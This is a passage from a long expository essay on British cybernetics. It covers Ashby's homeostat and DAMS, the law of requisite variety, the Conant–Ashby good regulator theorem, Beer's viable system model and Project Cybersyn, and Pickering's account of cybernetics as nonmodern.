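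But complete separation would not work for an animal that has to coordinate its actions. Ashby described a learner driver who steers towards the pavement whenever he tries to change gear. A skilled driver can change gear without affecting the steering, but can still combine the two when he needs to. Ashby concluded that a brain must consist of many small ultrastable systems with temporary connections between them. He called this a multistable system. A disturbance would affect a few parts, which would search for new settings while the rest kept theirs.

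He had already begun to build one, which he called DAMS, for Dispersive and Multistable System. It had a hundred valves, connected at random, with neon lamps in the circuits. A neon lamp conducts only when the voltage across it is high enough, so the lamps could join parts of the network for a while and then separate them. According to his journal on ashby.info, in September 1951 he wanted to show that the machine could deal with the statistics of its environment as well as with exact details.

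DAMS never did what Ashby had hoped. His index to his journal, reproduced on ashby.info as *DAMS (Dispersive and Multistable System)*, lists several reasons. One entry reads "DAMS is too small to show multistability". Separate adaptations need largely separate parts, and a hundred valves were probably too few. According to another entry, the neon lamps did not do the same job as the homeostat's relays. A relay closed when a magnet passed its limit, so the settings changed only after a failure, but a neon lamp lit whenever the voltage across it was high enough, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

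Ashby was also having trouble with the theory. In a later note on ashby.info, he concluded that a system can accumulate adaptations only if the feedback from a failure reaches roughly the parts that caused it. If the feedback reaches every part, it also changes the ones that were working. If each part has an even chance of being right after a change, and every failure changes all of them, about half will be wrong after each attempt, however long the search goes on. Dividing a system into parts therefore helps only if something directs the corrections to the right part, and in a randomly connected network nothing obviously does.

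Ashby neglected DAMS from March 1953 until August 1956, and later decided to build a second version. One of his last entries on the first version reads "DAMS was built by an ignoramus", which may be a joke at his own expense or a comment on assembling a machine without knowing how it will behave. Pickering says the project "foundered in interesting ways". Ashby had a good argument for joining parts loosely, but DAMS did not show how to do it.

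### Surviving the failures

An ultrastable system changes its connections only after a variable has passed a limit, so it has to fail before it can improve, and it must survive those failures. Ashby says the limits that trigger a change must lie inside the limits that kill, so that the system has time to try something else. The homeostat met this condition easily, because a magnet that swung too far did no damage and could stay there while the switches stepped. An aeroplane with an ultrastable pilot would need enough height to survive all the wrong connections the pilot tried before the right one.

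Some environments give no warning of danger. Ashby imagined connecting the homeostat to a powerful spring that would drag the magnets off centre if they reached one particular position. Nothing in the machine would steer it away from that position, because nothing abnormal would happen until the spring was released. Animals have the same weakness. A cat stalks its prey so that the prey notices no change until the cat pounces, and people who poison vermin make sure that the first dose is lethal, because a sick rat might learn to avoid the bait.

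The length of each trial also matters. The switches may leave a good setting before the magnets can return if they move too quickly, or let a bad setting do serious damage if they move too slowly. Ashby chose two or three seconds for the homeostat. He thought that animals also often give up too soon or persist too long.

Ashby counted these weaknesses in his theory's favour, since he wanted a copy of the living brain and living brains fail in the same ways. This is weak support, because any creature that learns by trial and error will be helpless against a danger that kills it the first time, whatever its learning mechanism. The shared failures suggest that animals rely on trial and error, but don't show that they do it the way the homeostat did.

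### Setting the limits

Somebody or something also has to set the limits. Ashby set the homeostat's at about 45 degrees. The machine could change its connections in hundreds of thousands of ways, but none of these changes moved the limits. If he had put them in the wrong place, the machine would still have worked to stay within them. Ashby warned that a system with badly placed limits may pursue the wrong goal, or do nothing while its essential variables approach a dangerous level.

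Animals inherit many of their limits, and pain often marks them. Ashby described a seven-year-old girl born without any sense of pain. As a baby she crawled over rocks at the seaside until the skin came off her hands and knees. At home, her mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. Her injuries didn't make her change what she was doing, because she felt no pain when she passed a limit.

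The homeostat therefore partly supports both histories of cybernetics. Ashby did not know which connections it would settle on, as the adaptive reading emphasises, but he set the limits it had to meet, which fits the command reading. Pickering points out that Ashby could also decide which units adapted, either by letting them all adjust to each other or by fixing the circuits of one so that the others had to adapt to it. He thought of social planning as mutual adaptation between planners and the people they planned for, and of psychiatric treatment as the patient adapting to the doctor.

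## What does the law of requisite variety allow a controller to do?

The homeostat could recover from a disturbance only if one of its switch combinations suited the disturbance. In his 1956 textbook, Ashby worked out how many different responses any regulator needs, whether it is a machine, an animal or a government. He called the result the law of requisite variety, where variety is the number of distinguishable states something can take, or the logarithm of that number.

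### A game on a table

Ashby introduced the law as a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator, who can both see a table of outcomes. D first chooses a row. R sees this choice and then chooses a column. The entry where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is the target.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
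| 3 | c | b | a |

If the target is a, R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force b or c every time. In another table, some row might not contain the target, and D could win by choosing that row.

The table represents whatever the regulator has to take as given, which Ashby calls "the hard external world". For a thermostat, the rows are changes in the weather, the columns are heating settings, and the letters are the resulting room temperatures.

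To get a general result, Ashby considered only tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. On such a table, if R always gives the same reply, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. A badly insulated room with its heating fixed at one level is roughly like this, because every change in the weather changes the indoor temperature. Ashby left out the other tables because they make the game too easy by sometimes letting R use one reply to get the same outcome from two disturbances.

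### The bound

Suppose that D has nine moves and R has three. An outcome can appear only once in each column, so it can appear at most three times in the whole table. R ends up with one outcome in each of the nine rows, and no more than three rows can share an outcome. At least three different outcomes must therefore occur if D plays every row. In general:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

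When variety is measured as a logarithm, the division becomes a subtraction. If V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, then V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R). In bits, where one bit is a choice between two equal possibilities, nine disturbances have a variety of 3.170 and three responses have a variety of 1.585. The variety of the outcomes is therefore at least 1.585 bits, or three outcomes.

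For example, suppose a tank ends each night with 1 to 9 litres too much water, always a whole number. Its keeper can drain 0, 3 or 6 litres. If he drains nothing when the excess is 1 to 3 litres, 3 litres when it is 4 to 6, and 6 litres when it is 7 to 9, the tank always ends up 1, 2 or 3 litres too full. With three settings, he cannot reduce the nine possible levels to fewer than three. To reach the same level every time, he would need nine settings.

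Now suppose he can drain only 0, 1 or 2 litres. He can still limit the outcomes to three, but these are 1, 4 and 7 litres too much, and 7 litres might flood the floor. He achieves the same variety in both cases, because variety measures only how many outcomes remain possible, not how far they are from the goal.

The bound is also only a minimum, and a regulator may not be able to reach it. In the table of nine rows and three columns that Ashby printed to illustrate the law, R cannot get below five outcomes. One row has the same letter in all three columns, so R's reply makes no difference. No two rows among that one and four others share a letter, so those five rows must produce five different outcomes. Having enough responses is necessary for good regulation but doesn't guarantee it.

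Ashby pointed out that no experiment or invention could overturn the law, because it is a fact about how people can arrange letters in a table. But only observation can show whether a real situation resembles the table.

### Shells, knowledge and channels

Many real regulators have some passive protection. A tortoise's shell reduces many different bites and blows to much the same slight disturbance, while a fencer without armour has to watch for each attack and parry it. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to the number of disturbances divided by the product of k and the number of responses. With nine disturbances, three responses and a k of 3, a single outcome becomes possible. Heylighen and Joslyn call passive protection "buffering" and subtract it as a separate term, K.

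They also add a term from the systems theorist Arvid Aulin for how well the regulator knows which response to choose:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

Here H is entropy, a measure of variety that takes account of how probable each state is, and E is the outcomes that matter to the system. H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response when the disturbance is known. If the tank keeper chooses a setting at random, the night's excess gives no information about his choice, so H(R|D) equals H(R). The two terms cancel, and his three settings do not lower the minimum value of H(E).

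Information about a disturbance also has to reach the regulator in time, and the response has to reach the system. Ashby concluded that a regulator can regulate only as much as it can communicate. He knew a similar result from the engineer Claude Shannon, who had shown that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than its capacity allows. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby explains that he noticed the connection only after finding his own law.

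An exercise in his textbook applies this to a general. Ten enemy divisions can each manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in all. The general's ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. Together they supply 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of what he would need to counter everything the enemy might do. Even with perfect intelligence, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. But the calculation assumes that every difference in the enemy's movements matters. If the general only needs to know which of two bridges the enemy will cross, he needs one bit.

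Ashby applied the same reasoning to Hitler's control over Germany, which was commonly described as total. He wrote that, by the law, it amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He added that the future would have to test this claim, and that its main virtue was its exactness. The claim is plausible as a limit on what one man can personally notice and answer, but misleading as a measure of a dictator's power, because a dictator works through thousands of officials and can forbid actions he would otherwise have to deal with.

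### More responses or fewer disturbances

Ashby considered several remedies for a regulator that faces more variety than it can handle. It can accept a wider range of outcomes, which he thought a rather trivial solution. It can acquire more responses. Or the disturbances may turn out to vary less than they seemed to, because some always occur together.

Because the law is a subtraction, adding one bit to the regulator's variety lowers the minimum variety of outcomes as much as removing one bit from the variety of the disturbances. A company whose helpline cannot handle the range of questions it receives could train its staff to answer more kinds of question or make callers choose from a menu of five. Stafford Beer later applied both approaches to organisations. Heylighen and Joslyn conclude from the law that a system should try to maximise its internal variety, but that conclusion depends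 on further assumptions about the resources the extra responses would require and what would happen if the disturbances were reduced instead.

A controller can reduce the variety of disturbances it faces in morally very different ways. Ashby was mainly interested in discovering regularities that already exist. If ten symptoms can each be present or absent, a doctor may have to deal with 1,024 combinations. If she discovers that they always appear together, she has only two cases to deal with, without having done anything to her patients. A prison governor who locks every cell also reduces the variety he has to deal with, but by taking choices away from the prisoners. Both appear in Ashby's inequality as a smaller V(D), so the law gives no reason to prefer understanding people to confining them.

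The law of requisite variety also does not determine who should be the regulator. Heylighen and Joslyn observe that the diagram of a control loop looks the same upside down, so that each side's goal becomes the other's disturbance. The prison governor treats escape attempts as disturbances, the prisoners can treat his searches the same way, and the law limits both sides.

Ashby left the choice of goal outside his theory, assuming throughout the book that "outside considerations have already determined what is to be the goal". When he moved from regulation to control, he added a third party, C, who chooses the target and whom R has to obey. On the first table above, C can ask for a, b or c and get it whatever D does. C is in full command, but only because R adapts its reply to each disturbance, which C doesn't have to know about. An adaptive machine can therefore be an excellent instrument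 of command, so showing that a device adapts does not by itself refute the command reading.

### A regulator that builds a regulator

A controller with limited capacity can use some of it to build a second regulator. Ashby imagined somebody who has to keep a water bath at a set temperature. The bath needs 100 corrections a day, each a choice between raising and lowering the temperature, which comes to 36,500 bits a year. This person could make every correction or build a thermostat. Ashby supposed that building one might take 1,000 bits of selection, since the builder has to choose the right parts and connect them correctly. Those 1,000 bits would then produce 36,500 bits of regulation a year.

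Ashby compared this with a crane, whose driver lifts a heavy load by moving a small handle. The fuel supplies the power and the driver only directs it, so the crane does not violate the conservation of energy. Similarly, the thermostat gets its information from the water, and none of it has to pass through the builder. In another of Ashby's examples, twenty men cannot control the temperature and humidity of 2,000 rooms by hand, but they might manage it as mechanics maintaining air conditioners.

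The figure of 36 is not very impressive, because it rests on an assumed 1,000 bits and depends on how long the machine lasts. Over ten years, the same thermostat would amplify its builder's work by a factor of 365, but it would still make only the same two corrections and would not help if the bath leaked. Ashby said that the gain depends on the disturbances being repetitive.

Regulators that learn can gain more capacity. In the homeostat, the relays and stepping switches acted as a first regulator, which searched for settings that would turn the magnets into a second regulator. Ashby thought genes worked in a similar way. They specify a brain that can learn, and the environment supplies much of what the adult brain needs, so adults can regulate more than their genes could have specified in detail. He asked whether people could likewise build a regulator "of much more than human capacity"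 to deal with society's troubles. He also suggested that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from the possible ones, and that a machine that amplified selection would therefore amplify intelligence. He had already written a paper on whether a chess-playing machine could outplay its designer.

The builder of such a regulator has to stop choosing its individual responses. If the owner of the water bath checked every correction, he would need the 36,500 bits he was trying to save. He can still look at the thermometer occasionally, and he still has to choose the right temperature, just as Ashby had to set the homeostat's limits correctly.

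### The good regulator theorem

The builder of a thermostat needs to know something about how water heats and cools, but it is less obvious that the thermostat itself must contain such knowledge. Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later tried to prove that a regulator must. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), whose title became a slogan, they argued that building a model is compulsory and not just one useful method among several.

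In their theorem, a system can be in various states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator gives a response, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. The best regulator is the one that makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, so that the outcomes vary as little as they can. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response to a particular state and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes.
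2. Make the response with the commoner outcome slightly more frequent and the other slightly less frequent. The probabilities of the outcomes become more unequal, so their entropy falls.
3. An optimal regulator leaves no room for such an improvement. All its responses to any one state must therefore lead to the same outcome.
4. For each state, the designer can keep one of these responses and drop the rest without affecting the outcomes. What remains is a rule that assigns one response to each state.

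Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system, but most people mean much more by a model. A thermostat that heats when the room is cold and stops when it is warm follows such a rule without predicting how fast the room will cool. Even a switch stuck in one position can count as a model, because if one response produces the same outcome in every state, the simplest optimal regulator always gives that response. Such a regulator carries no information about the system. The 1970 theorem allows these easy cases, which Ashby's 1956 assumption had excluded.

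The slogan is too strong in other ways. Conant and Ashby's abstract calls the regulator "isomorphic" with the system, which normally implies a one-to-one match, but their proof allows many system states to share a response. The proof also applies only to the simplest optimal regulators. They concede that others may perform equally well without being models, but dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex". Finally, "good" means only that the outcomes are predictable, so a heating system that always kept a nursery at 50 degrees would count as optimal.

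Conant and Ashby nevertheless hoped that the theorem would become the basis of a theoretical neurology, because a successful brain would have to learn by forming models of its environment. Their proof shows only that the simplest optimal regulator follows a rule connecting conditions to actions. Heylighen and Joslyn distinguish such a rule from a model that lets its owner predict the result of an action without performing it. A brain might regulate well with many rules and few predictions.

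This distinction matters for the adaptive reading of cybernetics. If a controller needed a full model of whatever it controlled, nobody could control a system too complex to describe, and Andrew Pickering would struggle to present Ashby as a theorist of coping with such systems. The theorem as proved is compatible with Pickering's reading, because someone can have a workable rule for acting on a system without being able to explain how the system works.

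Conant and Ashby's view of feedback is more awkward for Pickering. They called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because it has to wait until something has gone wrong. They preferred regulators that respond to the cause. For example, when icy air blows past a cow, its skin senses the cold and its body produces heat before its blood has cooled. Heylighen and Joslyn explain why feedback is still needed. A thermostat with an outdoor sensor might start heating when the weather turns cold, even though somebody has just switched on the oven. A regulator that acts only on warnings will make mistakes like this, and they will accumulate unless feedback from the result corrects them. Anticipation works best where a designer already knows which disturbances to expect, so the unpredictable systems that interest Pickering still need feedback.

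### Repairs and extensions in 2025

Control engineers have a more rigorous result of this kind, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s. The heater whose output depended on the room's shortfall always left a gap of 2 degrees, because it gave no heat when the shortfall was zero. To close the gap, the controller has to keep supplying steady heat at zero shortfall, which it can do by keeping a running total of past shortfalls and setting the heat by that total. It can then produce a constant signal by itself to match the constant demand. In general, a controller for a linear system must contain a copy of the process that generates a class of disturbances if it is to cancel them completely, even when the system's properties differ slightly from those expected. This model of the disturbances may be far simpler than the world they come from.

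In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) repeats the criticism that the 1970 proof does not establish its main claim, and proposes a version that does not require linear systems or known probabilities. He treats the world and the regulator as two computer programs. The complexity of the world's output is the length of the shortest program that could print it, so a steady temperature record is simple and an erratic one is complex. Ruffini defines Δ as the amount by which this complexity falls when the regulator is switched on rather than off. He defines M as the information the two programs share, measured by the number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately. A regulator contains a model of the world if M is greater than zero.

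Ruffini assumes that shorter programs are more probable, and proves that the probability of any particular world and regulator, given the output, is at most C × 2^M × 2^−Δ, where C is a constant. If Δ is 30 bits and M is 10, this upper limit is about a millionth of C. He concludes that a regulator that greatly simplifies the output (large Δ) is very unlikely to share only a little information with the world (small M).

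This conclusion goes further than the formula. The limit applies to one pair of programs at a time, and a huge number of individually improbable pairs may together be probable. For example, a building's own machinery might keep the temperature steady while a certain wire is live and let it swing erratically when the wire is dead. Attaching a battery to the wire would make the output much simpler, even though the battery contains almost no information about the building. The battery only switches on the building's own regulation, but a measure that compares "on" with "off" cannot distinguish this from regulation by the battery itself.

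Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, propose using the theorem to design world models, the compressed internal pictures of an environment that some AI systems learn and use to choose actions. They describe good regulation as a one-to-one match between the states of the regulator and those of the system, which is more than Conant and Ashby proved. They also say that a regulator with far more states than its system will regulate badly because it introduces ambiguity. That may be true of some learning systems, but it doesn't follow from Ashby's law, which sets a minimum for the regulator's variety and no maximum.

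Alicea and colleagues are more persuasive about where regulation breaks down. They compare some environments to a sandpile, which absorbs added grains for a while and then collapses in avalanches of unpredictable size. A regulator in such an environment needs enough time between avalanches to recover its balance. The 1970 theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the probabilities of the system's states stay constant or change slowly enough for the regulator to keep up.

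## How is Beer's viable system governed?

Conant and Ashby's theorem starts from a list of a system's possible states and their probabilities. Stafford Beer worked on systems for which nobody could write such a list. His first book, *Cybernetics and Management* (1959), sorted systems by how complicated they were and by whether their behaviour was certain or only probable. Among simple systems, a window catch is certain and a tossed penny uncertain; among complex ones, a computer is certain and a firm's stockholding uncertain. "Exceedingly complex" systems, such as the brain and the company, are also uncertain, but no amount of data would make them fully known, as Pickering explains in *The Science of the Unknowable* (2006).

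A head office can still manage such a system as a black box, without knowing how every machinist in a factory works. But by Ashby's law of requisite variety, the office needs enough different responses, and it cannot plan them in advance if nobody can foresee what will happen. Beer first thought of borrowing a controller that already had many responses, and he looked for one in nature.

### Ponds and mice as managers

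In the 1950s engineers were talking about an automatic factory that would run without workers. Beer compared it to a "spinal dog", a dog with its nervous system severed below the brain. It still has reflexes but cannot learn. Beer wanted to give the factory a brain, which he called the U-Machine. This would be a homeostat that kept the firm's internal condition in balance with its market. By 1960 he had set up a simulation at Templeborough Rolling Mills, which belonged to the steel company he worked for. Clerks reduced each day's figures to twelve numbers, six about the mill and six about its economic surroundings. The mill's managers did the job of the U-Machine, since nobody had built one.

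Beer did not want to design a controller for the system, because a designer needs a blueprint and the controller had to deal with events that no blueprint had allowed for. He therefore searched for natural systems with many possible states. Pickering lists some of the candidates from Beer's 1962 report. Beer described training young children to solve simultaneous equations by feedback alone, without teaching them the mathematics, and considered a similar approach with mice. He tried to make water fleas swallow iron filings so he could influence them with magnets, and he tried to communicate with single-celled pond organisms by light. His last candidate was a whole tank of pond life, including a leech, and he tinkered with the tank "from time to time in the middle of the night".

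None of Beer's biological systems ever ran a factory, which Pickering blames on the practical difficulty of connecting them to one. In the Santiago Boys interview *Andy Pickering*, he adds that the water fleas excreted the iron into their water, and that Beer never found a way to make the factory's state matter to the pond.

That second difficulty seems to be more than practical. A pond settles into conditions that suit its own plants and animals. It could manage a rolling mill only if those conditions coincided with the ones in which the mill does well, and somebody would have to decide what doing well meant and reward the pond accordingly. A pond may therefore have all the variety a factory manager could want without that variety serving the factory.

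### Five functions

In the early 1960s Beer abandoned living controllers and assigned their intended roles to people. This led to the viable system model, which he published in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). "Viable" means capable of independent existence. Beer (1989) argues in *The Viable System Model* that any viable system needs five functions, numbered One to Five. The last column of the table shows what they might be in an imaginary firm with three plants, making kettles, irons and saucepans.

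| Function | Task | In the firm |
|---|---|---|
| One: operations | Do the work that makes the organisation what it is | The three plants |
| Two: coordination | Stop the operations from getting in each other's way | A shared timetable for deliveries |
| Three: present management | Divide money, staff and materials among the operations, and audit them | The production director |
| Four: outlook | Study the outside world and the future | Research and forecasting staff |
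| Five: policy | Settle what the organisation is for, and balance present needs against future ones | The board |

Beer based the layout on the human nervous system, with the board as the cortex, but he insisted the resemblance was more than an analogy. He claimed that brains and firms share a structure because both must survive in a changing environment. He also mentioned a biologist who had fitted the model to a cell and a honeybee colony.

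This claim is hard to falsify. The obvious test is to look for an organisation that survives without one of the functions. Beer replied that such an organisation might not last, and he described universities and hospitals as operating at the margins of viability. Unless the model specifies how soon a defective organisation should fail, no survivor can count against it. He also called the number five arbitrary, since dividing the functions differently would have produced another number.

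The model works better as a checklist for finding faults, which is largely how Beer used it as a consultant. He reckoned an experienced user could find about half a dozen causes of concern in a day or so. One common fault is that nobody is seriously studying the future. Board members have usually been promoted from running current operations, so when something goes wrong in a plant they rush back to the kind of problem they understand. The firm then reacts to each crisis but cannot plan. Beer compared it to a cat without a cerebrum, which kicks when prodded.

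The model is also recursive, meaning each operation is itself a viable system with the same five functions. The kettle plant has its own assembly lines, timetable, production manager, people who look at new designs, and somebody who settles its policy. The plant's manager belongs to the top of one system and to the operations of a larger one. In *The Elemental Organisational Unit*, a recorded lecture, Beer illustrated this with the armed forces. Defence consists of the army, navy and air force, the army consists of infantry, tanks and artillery, and so on down to individual people.

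### Filtering up and amplifying down

A market can do more things than a factory can respond to, and a factory can do more things than its managers can follow. Borrowing terms from electrical engineering, Beer called anything that reduces this variety an attenuator and anything that increases it an amplifier. Advertising is an amplifier because it extends a firm's influence over its customers. Beer counted market research as an attenuator because it reduces a mass of possible customers to a few groups the firm can target.

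Beer used ratios for the messages that go up to management. Suppose the kettle plant makes 800 kettles a day. It could make 1,000 with its present equipment, and 1,250 if the firm removed its bottlenecks. Its productivity is 800/1,000, or 0.8. Its latency, Beer's term for the share of its potential that it could reach now, is 1,000/1,250, also 0.8. Its overall performance is the product of the two, 0.64. If that number suddenly drops, somebody at head office who knows nothing about kettles can see that something has gone wrong. A statistical filter discards ordinary daily variation and passes on only unusual changes.

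A ratio like this hides a great deal, since a strike, a flu epidemic or a broken machine might all lower it in the same way. But hiding the details also protects the plant, because a head office that cannot see how the kettle lines arrange their shifts is less likely to interfere with them. The choice of filter therefore affects how much freedom the plant has, and whoever designs the filters has some power over both the plant and head office.

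Amplifying instructions from management takes more than sending them to more people. Beer contrasted a map reference, a few digits from which a soldier can work out a whole route, with an instruction to cut all costs by 10 per cent, which doesn't specify what to cut. Collecting more information doesn't necessarily help either. Beer observed that psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so however finely they distinguished their patients, they had to sort them into those few treatments.

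### A supplier fails

Suppose the kettle plant's supplier of heating elements goes bankrupt. The plant's manager finds another supplier and orders 800 elements a day. If they arrive before the old stock runs out, head office has no reason to act and may never hear about it.

Now suppose the iron plant already buys 500 elements a day from the same supplier, and both plants want their deliveries first thing on Monday. The coordination staff can stagger the deliveries without telling either plant what to produce, because both benefit from a timetable.

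But the supplier can make only 1,000 elements a day, and the plants want 1,300 between them. No timetable can produce the missing 300, and neither plant has any reason to give way. Present management may then intervene. It might give the iron plant its full 500 because a large customer is waiting for irons. That leaves 500 for the kettle plant, so its production falls from 800 to 500 a day and its performance figure from 0.64 to 0.4. The saucepan plant carries on as before. Auditors also visit the iron and kettle plants to count their stocks, since a manager who hopes for a larger share might understate what he has.

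Head office doesn't have to rely on the kettle plant's manager to admit that he is in trouble. Beer provided for alarm signals, which he called algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Like pain, they demand attention without explaining the cause. When the plant's figure drops sharply, the first alarm goes to the plant itself, which has an agreed time to fix the problem. If the figure hasn't recovered by then, the alarm goes automatically to the next level, and so on upwards. A serious enough alarm can reach the board without passing through the usual chain of managers.

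Meanwhile, the outlook staff discover that makers of heating elements are closing all over the country and propose that the firm make its own. Present management would rather spend the money on the plants it already has. Beer wanted these two functions to have equal weight in such arguments, so that neither present nor future needs always take priority. The board decides only what the two cannot settle, which may include whether the firm should keep making kettles.

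### When may a higher level intervene?

Beer's rule was that the higher functions should make "only that degree of intervention that is required to maintain cohesiveness". They may ration heating elements when two plants cannot agree, but they may not overrule the kettle plant's choice of paint just because the production director would choose better. This limit on command follows from the law of requisite variety as well as from any liking for freedom, because a director who tried to make every plant's decisions would run out of capacity.

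The rule is only as definite as the word "cohesiveness", and the production director who wants to intervene is also the person most likely to judge whether the firm's cohesion is at risk. *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?* (Thomas, 2006) quotes a 1980 review by the systems theorist Peter Checkland, who was alarmed that the supposedly autonomous units have only as much freedom as is compatible with the system's cohesion. Checkland and Beer describe the same rule, but Beer emphasizes how much freedom it leaves the units, while Checkland is concerned with who sets the limit.

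Beer suggested that people could calculate the right amount of freedom, which he called "in principle a computable function of systemic purpose as perceived". In practice he seems to have relied on judgement. He told his lecture audience they could see, without counting anything, that a process had more variety than its managers, and would know the system was in balance because everything would be calm. But calm is a poor test, since people may also be quiet because they are frightened.

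Order that a group's members produce themselves can be as harsh as order from above, and Beer had seen an example. He traced his model to his year as an army psychologist in 1947–48, when he was in charge of 180 illiterate soldiers whom a psychiatrist had graded as psychopathological. They kept order among themselves through violence in the barrack room, and Beer thought that this met every requirement of a military unit in its ends, though not in its means.

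When one company buys another, it usually promises to respect the new subsidiary's independence. Beer called this "poppycock", because a unit always loses some freedom when it joins a larger system. Critics objected that people, unlike livers, have free will, and he answered that people who find a system oppressive should leave it if they can. This answer is reasonable for an employee who can find another job but much weaker for a citizen, and the largest organisation to which Beer applied his model was a country.

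### Chile and Project Cybersyn

In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the agency that was nationalising Chile's industry, wrote to ask Beer for advice, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Project Cybersyn*. Beer discussed the plan with President Salvador Allende on 12 November, according to Medina's *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*. Project Cybersyn linked much of the country's industry by telex to one computer in Santiago. It had programs to filter the factories' figures and simulate the economy, and a control room where managers could discuss the results. In his interview with The Santiago Boys, Pickering says that the room was meant to send the lower levels proposals they could answer, not orders. But John Adams, reviewing a lecture by Beer in 1973, called the scheme "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny". Both descriptions had some basis in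 the design, which gave factories the first chance to solve their problems but also sent their figures to the capital. Beer later claimed to have brought 75 per cent of the "social economy" into the system, with 11 levels of recursion, whereas Pickering believes that the recursion was never fully put into practice and that information went from the factories to Santiago. The system was sometimes too slow to be of much use for surveillance. The web page *Beer's ideas* repeats a story about a cement factory manager who dealt with a coal shortage days before Cybersyn warned him of it. General Pinochet's coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project before it was fully working. Pickering reports that some factions in Chile hoped to go on using the equipment to issue orders, which the telex lines would have allowed.

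### Ulrich's charge

In 1981 the systems theorist Werner Ulrich published a critique of Cybersyn, which Thomas quotes at length. Ulrich borrowed Kant's distinction between theoretical reason, which explains what is the case, and practical reason, which guides people in deciding what ought to be. He then distinguished two meanings of "self-governing". A system has intrinsic control if it can keep itself stable without an outside controller, and intrinsic motivation if its members choose its purposes and take responsibility for them. Ulrich argued that Beer's model provides intrinsic control but ignores intrinsic motivation. In Chile the built-in purpose was efficient production, so the workers became better tools of industry, a result he called something close to "managerial fascism".

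That phrase is hard to justify for a project that an elected government ran for less than two years, but the distinction behind it is good. In the imaginary firm, the kettle plant is free to choose its suppliers, and its workers may even run it themselves, but this gives them no say in whether its success is measured in kettles, wages or hours of leisure.

Thomas defends Beer by dividing freedom into three questions, which he takes from the philosopher A. J. Ayer:

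1. Can people get what they want from the options they have? Somebody who wants tea at a conference can have it only if the organisers have provided tea and a way of asking for it. This is why Beer could call a book *Designing Freedom* without contradicting himself.
2. How wide is the range of options? Allende's coalition estimated that half a million Chilean families were homeless and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. Thomas argues that for these people higher production would have meant more freedom, which Ulrich overlooked.
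3. Who or what sets the range? Thomas answers that the model is a scientific description without values of its own, so nobody can blame it for the uses people make of it. He then argues that Allende's government respected democracy.

His second answer seriously weakens Ulrich's argument, which treated productivity as if it mattered only to managers. The third largely concedes Ulrich's point. If the model has no values of its own, its purposes must come from outside it, and nothing in the model ensures a president as good as Chile's in 1972.

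Beer did think about where purposes come from, so Ulrich was wrong if he thought that Beer had never noticed the question. Beer published a reply to Ulrich in 1983, and his 1989 paper cites it in connection with a conversation with Allende. Beer had assumed that the policy function of the Chilean state was the president, but Allende told him that it was the people. Beer admitted that the presidency could also fall into the hands of "a gang of thugs", as happened in 1973, and said that deciding who belongs to the policy function is profoundly difficult. His diagram does not help with this decision, because a junta can fill its fifth place as easily as an electorate can.

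Swann offers another defence in *Towards an anarchist cybernetics*, based on what he calls functional hierarchy. The five functions are different kinds of work, so the same people could do all of them at different times. For example, the members of a cooperative might make kettles on Monday and meet as the board on Tuesday. On this view, the policy function does not need a separate ruling group, though the members must still work out how to make policy together.

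Beer made two practical suggestions about that. For Chile he proposed giving people dials to show how pleased or displeased they were, with the combined result appearing beside a politician speaking on television. By his own principles this was a very narrow channel. A dial with ten positions carries at most 3.3 bits per reading, so a minister could learn that people disliked his speech but not what they would prefer. Beer's later method, Team Syntegrity, lets people say much more. It assigns one participant to each of the thirty edges of an icosahedron and one topic to each of its twelve corners. Participants join the discussions at both ends of their edge, so each topic has five people, who carry ideas between discussions. They can redefine the topics as they go, including the purposes of the group. This comes much closer to what Ulrich meant by intrinsic motivation, though only for about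 thirty people at a time.

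## Why does Pickering call British cybernetics nonmodern?

Beer's plan to put a pond in charge of a rolling mill came to nothing, but Andrew Pickering treats it as good evidence of how Beer saw the world. Pickering doubts that anyone could have thought of it without already believing that the world consists of systems too complex to understand fully. An engineer who expects to discover how a factory works will try to describe it and then write instructions for running it, while someone who thinks every description will fall short may look instead for something that already copes with surprises, such as a pond.

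In *The Cybernetic Brain*, Pickering extended this reasoning to British cybernetics in general. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Physics and similar sciences assume that the world has a definite structure, which scientists can discover and write down.
2. The British cyberneticians built devices and organisations that had to get along in surroundings nobody had fully described beforehand.
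3. These devices acted, registered what came back and changed what they did next. They therefore display a different ontology, in which things act on each other and can always produce something new.
4. The same ontology recurs in the cyberneticians' robots, psychiatry, management and art, and is what these projects have in common.
5. People who see the world this way build and do different things, so the old projects can serve as models for new ones.

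The first four claims are about science and its history, and the fifth is a recommendation.

Pickering borrows the word "nonmodern" from Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, who believed that modern thought keeps people and things strictly apart. In his interview with Cosmonaut, Pickering says that cybernetics instead studies what happens when the two are coupled. He calls British cybernetics nonmodern for this reason, and because it doesn't expect anyone to know the world completely.

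### Ontological theatre and the dance of agency

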